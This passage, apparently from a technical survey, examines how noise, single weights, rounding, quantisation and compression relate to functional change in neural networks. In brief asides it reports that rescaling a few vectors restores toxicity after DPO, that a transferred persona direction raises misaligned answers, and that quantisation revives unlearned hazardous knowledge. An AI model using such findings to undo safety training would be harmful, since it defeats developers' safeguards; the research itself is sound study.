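There is good evidence that these updates taught the models very little and only brought out abilities they already had. The neurons that promote toxic text came from GPT-2's original training. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K was already in the weights and that only the style of the answers, such as their length, had to change. Drake and Eberstadt took the persona direction from one model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activations on the questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

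Repeated sampling supports the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-3B solved 20% of 40 competition problems on a single attempt before training, and 35% after RL on chosen entries. But the version with random entries, which hardly differs from the untrained model, solved 87.5% of the problems in at least one of 64 attempts. The original model could therefore already produce most of the correct solutions, and training made them more likely on the first attempt.

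None of this makes the functional change small. Functional distance compares outputs on stated inputs, and the result is the same whether an ability is new or was there all along. Suppose a network computes

$$f(x) = x + s\,g(x),$$

where $g$ is a sub-network with millions of weights and outputs of about 100, and $s$ is a single weight with the value 0. Raising $s$ to 0.01 changes every output by about 1. If $g$ did not exist, training would have to build it first, which could mean moving millions of weights. The change in the function would be the same in both cases. What the existing sub-network reduces is the distance that the weights have to travel.

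The objection has force if we care about what someone could easily make the model do. By that standard, GPT-2 after DPO is still close to the original, since rescaling seven key vectors restores its toxicity. This matters to a developer about to publish the weights, because anyone could then make such a change. A developer who serves the model but keeps the weights private has more reason to care about the outputs users will see, which have changed a great deal.

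Training only a few numbers limits how much new information an update can add. The 13 numbers trained by Morris and colleagues hold 208 bits, and almost everything else in their method is either fixed in advance or computed from the original weights. The update therefore cannot contain more new facts than fit into about 26 characters of plain text. A small L2 distance does not set a comparable limit, because billions of weights that each change slightly can together store a lot of new information.

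## What random noise and single-weight changes do to a trained model

Random noise, unlike fine-tuning, moves the weights in no preferred direction. Adding noise of a given size to a model shows how much distance alone affects what the model computes, which provides a baseline for judging other updates.

### Noise on every weight

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added a random number to every weight of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The numbers came from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.001. They then tested the perturbed models on several tasks without any further training. Their term for the share of noise draws that raise a score by at least a margin $m$ is solution density:

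$$\delta(m) = \mathbb{P}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 I)}\left[\,s(\theta_0 + \epsilon) \ge s(\theta_0) + m\,\right],$$

where $s$ is the model's score on a task. If 30 of 1,000 draws raise accuracy by five points or more, the density at that margin is 3%.

On GSM8K, the share of draws that matched or beat the original model rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share that gained at least five points also grew with model size.

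Chance alone can explain a density of about 50% at a margin of zero. If noise changes some answers at random, for better as often as for worse, about half of the draws will match or beat the original. These figures therefore mainly show that large models tolerate this noise and small ones do not. Gains of five points are better evidence of real improvement, but some may also be luck because every score comes from a limited number of questions.

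Gan and Isola also asked whether the same draws do well on every task. They ranked 500 draws on each of seven tasks and computed what they call spectral discordance:

$$\mathcal{D} = 1 - \frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{j \neq k} C_{jk}.$$

$M$ is the number of tasks, and $C_{jk}$ is the correlation between the draws' percentile ranks on tasks $j$ and $k$. $\mathcal{D}$ is 0 if the same draws do best on every task, and 1 if a draw's rank on one task carries no information about its rank on another. $\mathcal{D}$ increased with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that the weights of a large pretrained model are surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, each better at some tasks and worse at others.

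But $\mathcal{D}$ also approaches 1 when the differences between draws are mostly measurement error, because errors on separate tests are unrelated. In a small model, a draw that does general damage lowers all the scores together, which keeps $\mathcal{D}$ low. Part of the increase in $\mathcal{D}$ with model size could therefore come from large models' tolerance of noise.

How much a network's function changes over a given distance in weight space depends on what the network has learned. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves, added noise with $\sigma = 0.002$ to the weights, and had each noisy copy continue a straight line. Copies of a network trained on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes continued the line in many different ways, some better than the original. Copies of a network trained only on lines behaved almost alike and were nearly perfect. In an untrained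 network, the noise hardly affected the shape of the output.

Gan and Isola turned their finding into a method called RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to each new question by vote. On Countdown, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8% to 63.6%. Across tasks, it was competitive with reinforcement learning at equal training compute, though it has to run 50 models per question. The best single copy performed substantially worse than the vote.

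Some of the gains came from formatting. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the vote was correct on 86.7% of GSM8K questions. This includes 19.0 percentage points from questions the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions it had got wrong.

### Similar gains from a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then tested which weights have to change. Adding noise to all weights, followed by selection and voting, raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on Countdown from 66.6% to 90.8%. Perturbing any single block recovered much of this gain. Even perturbing a single component of the first block, such as one attention matrix, recovered at least 85% of it.

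They then left the weights alone and perturbed the outputs. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. To the vector of logits $\ell$, Dufour and colleagues added a random bias:

$$\ell_i = \ell + \sigma\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Copy $i$ keeps the same bias for every token and every question, and always picks the token with the highest resulting score. Selection and voting work as in RandOpt. For comparison, Dufour and colleagues took a majority vote over 50 answers per question from the original model, using ordinary random sampling with no added noise and no selection.

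| Accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct (%) | Original | Noise on all weights | Bias on logits | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| Countdown | 66.6 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.4 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

The logit bias's lead on MATH-500 depends on the search budget. Both methods chose from 1,000 copies, and with 5,000 copies weight noise reached 80.7%. Dufour and colleagues also ran a matched comparison using Gan and Isola's code and 5,000 copies for each method. The two methods did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was significantly better on three. The evidence supports the claim that biasing a frozen model's logits can produce about the same gains as weight noise, but not that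 it is generally better.

A random bias on the outputs can raise accuracy through voting and selection. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so that their logits differ by 2.2. With $\sigma = 2$, the value used for OLMo, the less likely token gets the higher logit in about 22% of copies. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, this happens in about 5%. The copies therefore disagree mostly where the model is unsure. If their wrong answers vary while their correct answers agree, the vote favours the correct answer. Selection helps by discarding copies whose bias suits the task badly.

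Selection matters more for weak models. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 12.5% originally and 37.4% with weight noise, selection and voting. Sampling and voting alone reached 34.3% at the best randomness setting.

A score can also rise without the model getting better at the task. On one of the seven tasks, sorting chemical reactions into ten classes, both methods in the matched comparison raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 6.3% to 31.9%. A model would get exactly 31.9% by always choosing the most common class.

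### What the first-order argument shows

Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity between the two methods with a linear approximation. For small noise,

$$\ell(x, \theta_0 + \sigma\epsilon) \approx \ell(x, \theta_0) + \sigma J(x)\,\epsilon,$$

where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian of the logits. Weight noise then acts mainly by shifting the logits. To test this, they ran OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on fixed texts and looked at every position where noise changed the highest-scoring token. At $\sigma = 0.001$, the approximation predicted the same new token in 89.7% of cases. At 0.004 it did so in 47.2%, and at 0.006 in 25.3%.

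The test shows that the linear approximation works fairly well for noise of 0.001. It does not show that weight noise is equivalent to a fixed bias, because the shift $J(x)\,\epsilon$ depends on the text $x$. Any sufficiently small update also acts through a first-order shift in the logits, even one that teaches the model something. The better evidence is that a frozen model makes similar gains.

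Gan and Isola inferred from RandOpt's success that there are specialists near the original weights. This evidence undermines that inference, because selecting and voting can raise accuracy with or without nearby specialists. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that their reply does not show that specialists are absent. Their language experiments also stop at models with 7 billion weights, while the density measurements go up to 32 billion.

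They looked for specialists among the best noisy copies of OLMo on Countdown. The best copy gained 11 points on the questions used to select it but only 2.4 points on new ones, so most of its apparent gain was luck. They also compared the directions of the 50 best noise vectors and found no clustering, with an average cosine similarity of 0.00006.

The comparison of directions is much weaker evidence, because it could not have detected a shared direction even if a single direction in weight space decided the score. In that case, the best 1% of draws would extend about 2.7 standard deviations along that direction, but the total length of a noise vector with 7 billion entries is about 84,000 standard deviations. The cosine similarity between two of the selected vectors would therefore be about $2.7^2 / 84{,}000^2$, or one billionth.

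### How far the noise moves the weights

Gan and Isola do not report L2 distances, but we can calculate them. If each of $d$ weights moves by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\|\epsilon\|_2 \approx \sigma\sqrt{d}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.001$, the distance is about 84 for a model with 7 billion weights and about 35 for one with 1.2 billion. According to an erratum, the code reused the same noise for matrices of the same shape, which does not affect the expected squared distance.

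In a study of unlearning, Chen and colleagues report that four common methods moved the weights of Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 1.2 billion of them, a distance of 0.57 to 0.88. Adding noise of 0.001 to each weight would move a model of that size 40 to 60 times as far.

Such figures are directly comparable only if they use the same formula, and some researchers divide the distance by the number of weights or its square root. Chen and colleagues define their distance as the plain L2 norm, and their own noise tests fit that definition. Noise of $\sigma = 0.002$ on the feedforward weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave a distance of about 202, which equals $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ = 10.2 billion weights. The units therefore match, but Gan and Isola measured the effects of noise on Qwen2.5 models, and a Llama model may have weights of a different typical size and respond to noise differently.

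A comparison within one model avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues added noise to the feedforward weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and, separately, applied an unlearning method called RMU to the model. After each change, they tested it on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | L2 distance | Cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
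| Original | 0 | 58.3 | 78.8 |
| Noise of 0.004 on feedforward weights | 404 | 56.2 | 74.0 |
| Unlearning with RMU | 26.3 | 47.9 | 78.2 |

The noise moved the weights 15 times as far as unlearning did, but it lowered the cybersecurity score by only 2 points, compared with 10 for unlearning. On MMLU, the noise lowered the score by almost 5 points and unlearning by less than 1. Which change had the larger effect therefore depends on the test. These results come from a single noise draw, so small differences mean little.

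Raw distances are also hard to compare across model sizes. Noise of 0.001 moves a model with 0.5 billion weights a distance of about 22 and one with 32 billion a distance of about 180. But on GSM8K the smaller model got worse in nearly every draw, while the larger one did at least as well as before in most draws.

Dividing the distance by $\sqrt{d}$ gives the typical change per weight, which is 0.001 in both models. The division therefore removes the effect of model size on the measure, but not the difference in the models' tolerance. The unlearning updates on Llama-3.2-1B typically change each weight by about 0.00002.

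To interpret the size of an update, one can therefore add random noise of the same length to the same model and compare how much each changes the outputs. The noise should be confined to the layers that the update changed, because layers differ in sensitivity, and several draws are better than one. If the update changes the outputs far more than the noise does, the difference must come from the update's direction, as it did for the aligned update to the 4,096-wide matrix.

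### Single weights that a model depends on

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting just one of a language model's billions of weights to zero can wreck the model. They call such a weight a super weight.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1 | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1 | 1,211 |
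| 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.2 | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, its main activation restored | 50.1 | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights are larger than the super weight, so zeroing them moves the model further in L2 distance than zeroing the super weight does. Yet zeroing them does far less damage.

The super weight is in the output matrix of an early feedforward block. It multiplies the exceptionally large activation of one neuron in that block, and the product dominates one coordinate of the residual stream. Because each block adds its result to the stream, this huge value persists through all later blocks. Its size and position are the same for every prompt. Setting the super weight to zero shrinks the value by 75%.

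Without the super weight, the model puts too much probability on very common tokens. The probability of "the" roughly doubles, that of a full stop rises about fivefold, and that of a comma about tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next token is "the", at 9.0%.

Yu and colleagues tested how much of the damage comes from the missing huge value by putting it back by hand where it first appears. This restored about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also matter in other ways, for example through its effect on other tokens.

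Each model examined had at most six super weights, which were found by running one prompt and looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of the feedforward output matrices. In two instruction-tuned models, the super weights were in the same positions as in the pretrained versions.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the effect in five models using the published positions. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. The largest weights in that model are about 0.83 in magnitude, so zeroing two of them moves the model an L2 distance of at most 1.2. Noise of 0.001 on every weight would move it about 36.

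In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights they found in the feedforward output matrices and saw practically no effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the largest weights have a size of 1.20, so zeroing them moved the parameters farther than in OLMo-1B, but perplexity stayed at 12.21. The researchers infer that not all language models have super weights. However, they did not search these five models for activation spikes, which is how Yu and colleagues found super weights, so the models may have super weights elsewhere. The test does show that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

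They also trained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions. Training the largest 100 lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing, and training the largest 4,096 lowered it to 26.3%. Training 4,096 random weights in the feedforward output matrices raised accuracy to 64.2%, though in only one run.

We can estimate how far the 100 weights moved by using the training settings. Three passes over 2,251 examples in batches of 16 make about 420 steps. The optimiser moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate, 0.0001, per step, so no weight moved more than about 0.04, and the Euclidean length of the whole update was at most about 0.4. That was enough to destroy the model's performance on the test.

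Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feedforward blocks called experts, may have a similar weakness on a larger scale. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a very small set of experts that are crucial to the model's computation.

### Layers that can return to their starting values

Sensitivity also varies between whole layers. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained image classifiers, then reset one layer at a time to the random values it had before training, while keeping the other layers trained. They call a layer critical if resetting it ruins the network and ambient if resetting it makes almost no difference.

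In a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, the first layer was critical (resetting its weights badly hurt performance) and the others were ambient (resetting them had little effect). Zhang and colleagues measured how far each layer had moved during training, using the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of weights, and the largest change in any single weight. Neither measure was obviously related to how well the network tolerated resetting that layer.

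Some ambient layers had barely moved, so it is unsurprising that resetting them did little. But *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which describes these experiments, notes that the later layers of common image classifiers tended to change a lot by both measures and still tolerated a reset.

The values a layer is reset to also matter. In the small digit network, replacing any layer's values with fresh random ones reduced accuracy to chance, even though the fresh values came from the same distribution as the original starting values. This is probably because the other layers had adapted to the original starting values during training. In ResNets, blocks that could be reset to their original starting values with little loss of accuracy could also be reset to fresh ones, possibly because each block has a bypass that carries its input forward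 unchanged.

For a ResNet-152 trained on CIFAR-10, resetting one block raised the error rate from 8.5% to 8.7% on average. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a larger and harder set of images, resetting one block raised the average error rate from 34.7% to 38.5%, and the effect varied much more between blocks. These averages leave out the first block of each stage, where the bypass does not pass the input on unchanged. A layer's importance therefore depends on the task and the size of the network as well as its position.

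Zhang and colleagues also reset many layers of the ResNet-152 at once. Resetting all the individually ambient layers together gave poor results, but with a different grouping they could reset about half of the layers with much less harm. Squared L2 distances add up across layers, but effects on the function do not, so even if we know how far each layer moved, we cannot predict the effect of changing several layers together by adding up the effects of resetting each one alone.

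## How rounding and number formats distort weight comparisons

The distances in the previous sections treat weights as exact numbers, but computers store rounded ones. Rounding can hide a small update completely or make it look several times as large as it was.

### How bfloat16 stores a weight

Many developers train and store models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent $e$, and seven hold a whole number $m$ from 0 to 127. Together they represent

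$$w = \pm\,2^{e}\left(1 + \frac{m}{128}\right).$$

The gap between neighbouring values is $2^e/128$, so large weights have wider gaps than small ones. A weight of 0.5 has $e = -1$ and $m = 0$, and its neighbours are 0.498046875 and 0.50390625. Since computers round to the nearest value, any update between about −0.00098 and +0.00195 leaves the stored weight at exactly 0.5.

Suppose each training step adds 0.000003 to this weight, which is a typical step in RL. If the program keeps the weight only in bfloat16, the result of every step rounds back to 0.5 and the weight never changes. Many programs therefore keep a second set of weights, called master weights, in float32, a 32-bit format in which the gap between adjacent values at 0.5 is only about 0.00000006. They add the updates to the master weights and compute with a bfloat16 copy.

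| Steps of +0.000003 | Float32 master weight | Its bfloat16 copy | Weight kept only in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 600 | 0.5018 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 700 | 0.5021 | 0.5039 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.5030 | 0.5039 | 0.5 |

With 10,000 such weights, the master weights have moved an L2 distance of 0.18 after 600 steps, while the bfloat16 copies have not moved. After 700 steps, the master weights have moved 0.21 and the copies 0.39. Someone who compares only the bfloat16 files would see no change at step 600 and almost twice the real change at step 700.

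### Training without master weights

Losing small updates during training can change what a model learns. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) audited 12 open codebases for models that control robots from camera images and instructions. In nine of them, a default or documented recipe stores trainable weights in bfloat16 without a float32 copy. Five of the nine train LoRA adapters, at learning rates high enough for full-sized steps to survive rounding, and two of these five also train the part of the model that outputs the robot's actions. The other four train whole weight matrices.

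He checked the weights every 100 steps in his own runs without master weights (a float32 copy of the weights). At each check, at least 79% of the updates to bfloat16 weights had left the weights unchanged. He then compared success on simulated tasks with and without the float32 copy.

| Success rate (%) | Most weights in bfloat16 | Float32 copy |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, default learning rate | 59.3 | 69.5 |
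| SmolVLA, a tenth of the default | 4.3 | 49.3 |
| π0.5, default learning rate | 89.0 | 97.7 |
| π0.5, a tenth of the default | 5.1 | 80.9 |

The loss fell in every case, so it did not reveal the problem. For SmolVLA at the default learning rate, the gap shrank to about 4 points when the robot replanned after every 10 actions instead of every 50. The models trained at the low learning rate were also undertrained, even with the float32 copy. Singh points out that bfloat16 storage acts like a lower learning rate, so a higher rate might recover some of the lost performance, but he did not test this.

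### Does reinforcement learning change only a small part of a model?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after fine-tuning. RL left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices, and the updates had almost full rank, unlike LoRA updates.

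The researchers then repeated two training runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did at least as well as the originals. Between 90% and 94% of their weights matched the originals to within 0.00001, and all of them matched to within 0.0001. The match to within 0.0001 is weak evidence because both runs started from the same weights. Any weight that moved less than 0.00005 in each run counts as a match, even if the two runs moved it in opposite directions.

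Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. For bfloat16 weights larger than about 0.002, this tolerance makes no difference, because the smallest possible change is larger. But a weight of 0.0001 can change by almost 10% and still count as unchanged. For the model Eurus-7b-kto, the share of unchanged weights was 96.0% with this tolerance and 71.8% with a tolerance of 0.00000001. For a DeepSeek maths model, the share fell only from 68.5% to 68.1%. The smaller tolerance lowers some of the shares a lot, but in nearly all the models most weights still count as unchanged after RL.

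In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that KL divergence predicted forgetting better than any measure of weight change. They also traced the sparsity of the updates to bfloat16. When they repeated the training in float32, the models performed identically, but their updates were no longer sparse. The paper's discussion of this test gives no numbers, as Singh also notes.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights by RL, using a learning rate of 0.000003. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. The optimiser, Adam, typically moves a weight by at most about the learning rate. The median weight in these models was between 0.010 and 0.018, and Miahi and Belilovsky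 estimate that a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes.

Nearly every weight has a non-zero gradient, so the earlier result does not mean that most of the network receives no training signal. But when users run the model with bfloat16 weights, a weight whose stored value stays the same contributes nothing to the change in the model's outputs. Miahi and Belilovsky use this to send only the changed values from the computers that train a model to those that generate its answers, and the number of changed values is the right measure for this purpose. For a 7-billion-weight model, their method reduces each transfer from 14 GB to about 140 MB, and the receiving computer reconstructs the weights exactly.

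### Is there a pattern behind the rounding?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight. They count two bfloat16 weights $w$ and $\hat w$ as unchanged if

$$|\hat w - w| \le 0.001 \cdot \max(|w|, |\hat w|).$$

Neighbouring bfloat16 values always differ by more than the test's tolerance, so the test counts a weight as unchanged only when its stored values are identical. RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged in the models the researchers examined, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%. The researchers confirmed that a higher learning rate removes most of this sparsity, but argue that rounding only reveals a bias in where RL moves the weights.

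Part of this argument is well supported. Their own RL runs on a 7-billion-weight model made about 1,200 updates with a learning rate of 0.000001 and float32 master weights. At that learning rate, a weight of 0.02 needs about 61 updates of 0.000001 in the same direction to change its bfloat16 value. If that value is the same at the end of training, the weight's updates must have been much smaller than the learning rate or have largely cancelled. Rounding explains why a small net movement doesn't show up in bfloat16, but not why the movement is small. The results of Sehanobish and Lovering suggest one reason: in their smallest model, the gradients of different steps cancelled much more under RL than in supervised fine-tuning.

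The share of weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged also depends on the training data, not just on whether the method is RL or supervised learning. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model by supervised learning on its own correct answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on data unlike the model's own outputs left only about 7% unchanged.

#### The three gates

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by three successive constraints, which they call gates. The first is a limit on how far each RL step changes the model's output distribution. RL trains on answers that the model itself generates, and common algorithms clip large changes in probability. If a step changes the KL divergence by at most $K$, and every direction it uses has a Fisher eigenvalue of at least $\mu$, then for small $K$ its length is at most about

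$$\|\Delta\theta\|_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}.$$

For $K = 0.0001$, the limit is 0.14 when $\mu = 0.01$ and 14 when $\mu = 0.000001$. The limit is therefore weak when a step can include movement in directions that hardly affect the outputs.

The second gate is the structure of the pretrained weights. Zhu and colleagues argue that RL steps mostly follow directions that have little effect on the outputs and avoid the principal directions, in which a matrix stretches its inputs most. This is in tension with the first gate, because a given KL limit allows the longest steps in the directions that affect the outputs least. The third gate is bfloat16 rounding, which hides the small movements that remain elsewhere.

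To test whether the bias depends on the pretrained model, the researchers compared five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changed weights also formed stripes along particular rows or columns of the attention matrices.

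They also examined what they call principal weights, the positions with the largest entries when each matrix is approximated using only its strongest directions. RL changed these positions less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. It also rotated the strongest directions of each matrix less than supervised fine-tuning did. But this rotation is at most proportional to the size of the update, so a smaller update could produce the same result without avoiding any direction. Comparing updates of equal length would separate the two explanations.

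#### The rotation experiment

The most direct test uses a symmetry of attention layers. Within a head, let $W_v$ be the matrix that produces the content to pass on and $W_o$ the matrix that writes it to the output. For any rotation $R$ and input $h$,

$$(h W_v R)(W_o R)^\top = h W_v R R^\top W_o^\top = h W_v W_o^\top .$$

Rotating both matrices changes their entries but not the function. Zhu and colleagues did this in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, and in one of them they also reordered the heads. They then trained the model with RL and compared which weights changed with those that changed in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others. They conclude that the geometry of the pretrained weights causes the bias.

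In the experiment, two models that compute the same function and are trained in the same way end up with different sets of changed weights, so the pattern of changes is not a property of the function. The experiment is weaker evidence that RL avoids sensitive directions, because a simpler mechanism, rounding, predicts the same outcome. Small bfloat16 weights change more easily than large ones, so runs from the same starting weights tend to change the same small weights. A rotation mixes the entries, which makes different weights small. Reordering heads also lowers the overlap unless the original order is restored before comparing positions. Repeating the comparison on the float32 master weights would remove the effect of bfloat16 rounding.

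Zhu and colleagues also trained only selected weights, which avoids comparing positions. The average score on four maths tests was 53.8% after training the principal half of the weights, 55.4% after training the other half, and 57.4% after training all of them. This supports their account, but the difference between the halves is small. Rounding may also contribute to it, since the principal weights are often large and their updates take longer to show in the bfloat16 copy.

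#### What happens when two such models are merged

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found that averaging the weights of two RL-trained models can impair their abilities, even if RL changes few weights. Two 7-billion-weight maths models trained by RL scored 76.3% on average on the MATH test, but their merged version scored 63.0%, below the 71.5% of the model they both started from. Merging two supervised models raised the score from an average of 58.5% to 71.9%.

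Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to updates that are sparse and nearly perpendicular to each other. This is compatible with the shared positions that Zhu and colleagues found, because the two RL models changed many of the same weights but often in opposite directions. One model had changed 14.3% of its weights and the other 23.3%, so by chance about 3.3% of weights would have changed in both. The overlap was 11.5%, and about half of those weights moved in opposite directions.

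However, opposing changes do not fully explain failed merges. In another pair, a maths model and a coding model, only about a tenth of the shared changes had opposite signs, but plain averaging still cut the score on a programming test from the coding model's 36.6% to 15.2%.

The measured share of unchanged weights depends heavily on the tolerance. Wu and colleagues went back to the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 and found that 77.4% of the weights of DeepScaleR, an RL-trained maths model, were unchanged. Zhu and colleagues had found 53.8% with their format-aware test, using the same model and starting point. Sparsity is not a reliable sign of RL either. In the counts by Wu and colleagues, 60.4% of the weights were unchanged in one supervised model and only 46.5% in one RL model.

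### Quantisation moves nearly every weight

Quantisation rounds weights much more coarsely than bfloat16 does. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values, usually multiplied by a scale that a group of weights shares. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and the 16 values are evenly spaced from $-3.5s$ to $3.5s$. The gap between neighbouring values is then about $0.47s$, and the typical rounding error is about $0.13s$. Rounding changes nearly every weight, and the relative weight change is about 13%.

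That is twice the 6.4% of the aligned update to the 4,096-wide matrix, which changed the outputs by four times their typical size. But rounding errors are mostly unrelated to a layer's inputs, so their effects mostly cancel, as in the random update. They would change the same matrix's outputs by only about 13% of their typical size. This is why careful 4-bit quantisation, such as QuaRot's, can lose so little accuracy.

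Dutta and colleagues showed in 2024 that compressed language models can keep nearly the same accuracy while many individual answers flip from right to wrong or wrong to right. They recommended reporting the share of flipped answers and the KL divergence alongside accuracy.

### When quantisation brings back unlearned knowledge

Coarse rounding can also undo a small update. In 2024 Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested language models after unlearning with methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge that unlearning should have removed, but 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

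Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain this by the small size of the weight changes. If a weight's original and unlearned values are both nearest to the same quantised value, both round to it. In the Llama model discussed in the previous section, unlearning typically changed each weight by about 0.00002. When quantised values are 0.01 apart, a change of that size moves only about 0.2% of the weights to a different value, so almost all the weights in the quantised unlearned model match those in the quantised original. Larger learning rates during unlearning can help, but they also increase the risk of damaging other abilities.

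Later work has found similar losses in other formats. Singh cites a 2026 study by Sahai, Raj and Srivastava on ternary models, which restrict each weight to three values. Exporting such a model through bfloat16 can undo most of the changes that training at a low learning rate made to those values. Developers should therefore test a model in the format people will run, because testing the training version can miss this reversal.

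### One bit per weight, or one weight in ten

Other researchers compress the update on purpose. BitDelta, which Liu, Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the original model and stores only the sign of each entry of the update, together with one scale per matrix:

$$\Delta W \approx \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\Delta W).$$

The scale $\alpha$ starts as the average absolute value of the update's entries, and a short training run then adjusts it to match the outputs of the fine-tuned model. The compressed models performed almost as well as the originals. If the update's entries follow a bell curve, the one-bit version differs from the full update by about 60% of the update's length before this training. An error that large can be harmless because the effects of its entries largely cancel in the outputs.

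DARE, which Le Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, deletes each entry of the update with probability $p$ and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$. As Wu and colleagues explain, this preserves the update on average, since an entry $\delta$ survives with probability $1-p$ and becomes $\delta/(1-p)$. For supervised models, Le Yu and colleagues could often delete 90% or even 99% of the entries with little loss in performance.

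With $p = 0.9$, DARE deletes 90% of an update's entries, and the compressed model is about three times as far from the fine-tuned model as the fine-tuned model is from the original. In the 4,096-wide matrix, the aligned update raises each output by 4.1. After the deletion, the output still rises by 4.1 on average, with a random error of about 0.19. The random update has an effect of only 0.064, so the same error is three times as large as the effect. DARE therefore preserves the part of an update in which the effects of many small changes add up.

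DARE's random error grows in proportion to the update. If the entries in the example were 0.01 instead of 0.001, the error would be 1.9, almost twice the typical output. Le Yu and colleagues found that DARE fails after continued pretraining, which changes the weights much more than ordinary fine-tuning. BitDelta gives every entry of a matrix the same size, so it would lose an update that depends on one large change. It also can't record that a weight stayed the same. If 90% of a matrix's entries are unchanged, as can happen after RL, the one-bit update has a cosine similarity of only about 0.32 with the real one before any adjustment.

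The merging experiments give some evidence of how deleting part of an RL update affects a model. For the 7-billion-weight models, Wu and colleagues used DARE with $p = 0.9$, which deletes nine tenths of each update, before averaging. The merged RL models scored within about two points of those merged without deletion, or slightly better. Both versions did poorly, so the damage came from merging, and deletion added little.

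DARE also casts doubt on the explanation that unlearned knowledge returns because rounding removes the update. If the original weights are spread evenly between the quantised values, rounding acts on a small update much as DARE does. Most weights round to the same value as before, and a few jump by a whole gap, which preserves the average change. For an aligned change of 0.00002 in each of 4,096 weights, with inputs of size 1, about eight weights jump by 0.01 and the output still changes by about 0.08. But the combined rounding errors of all the weights disturb the output by about 0.18. The knowledge may therefore return partly because this disturbance upsets a finely balanced suppression.

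### Stating how a comparison was made

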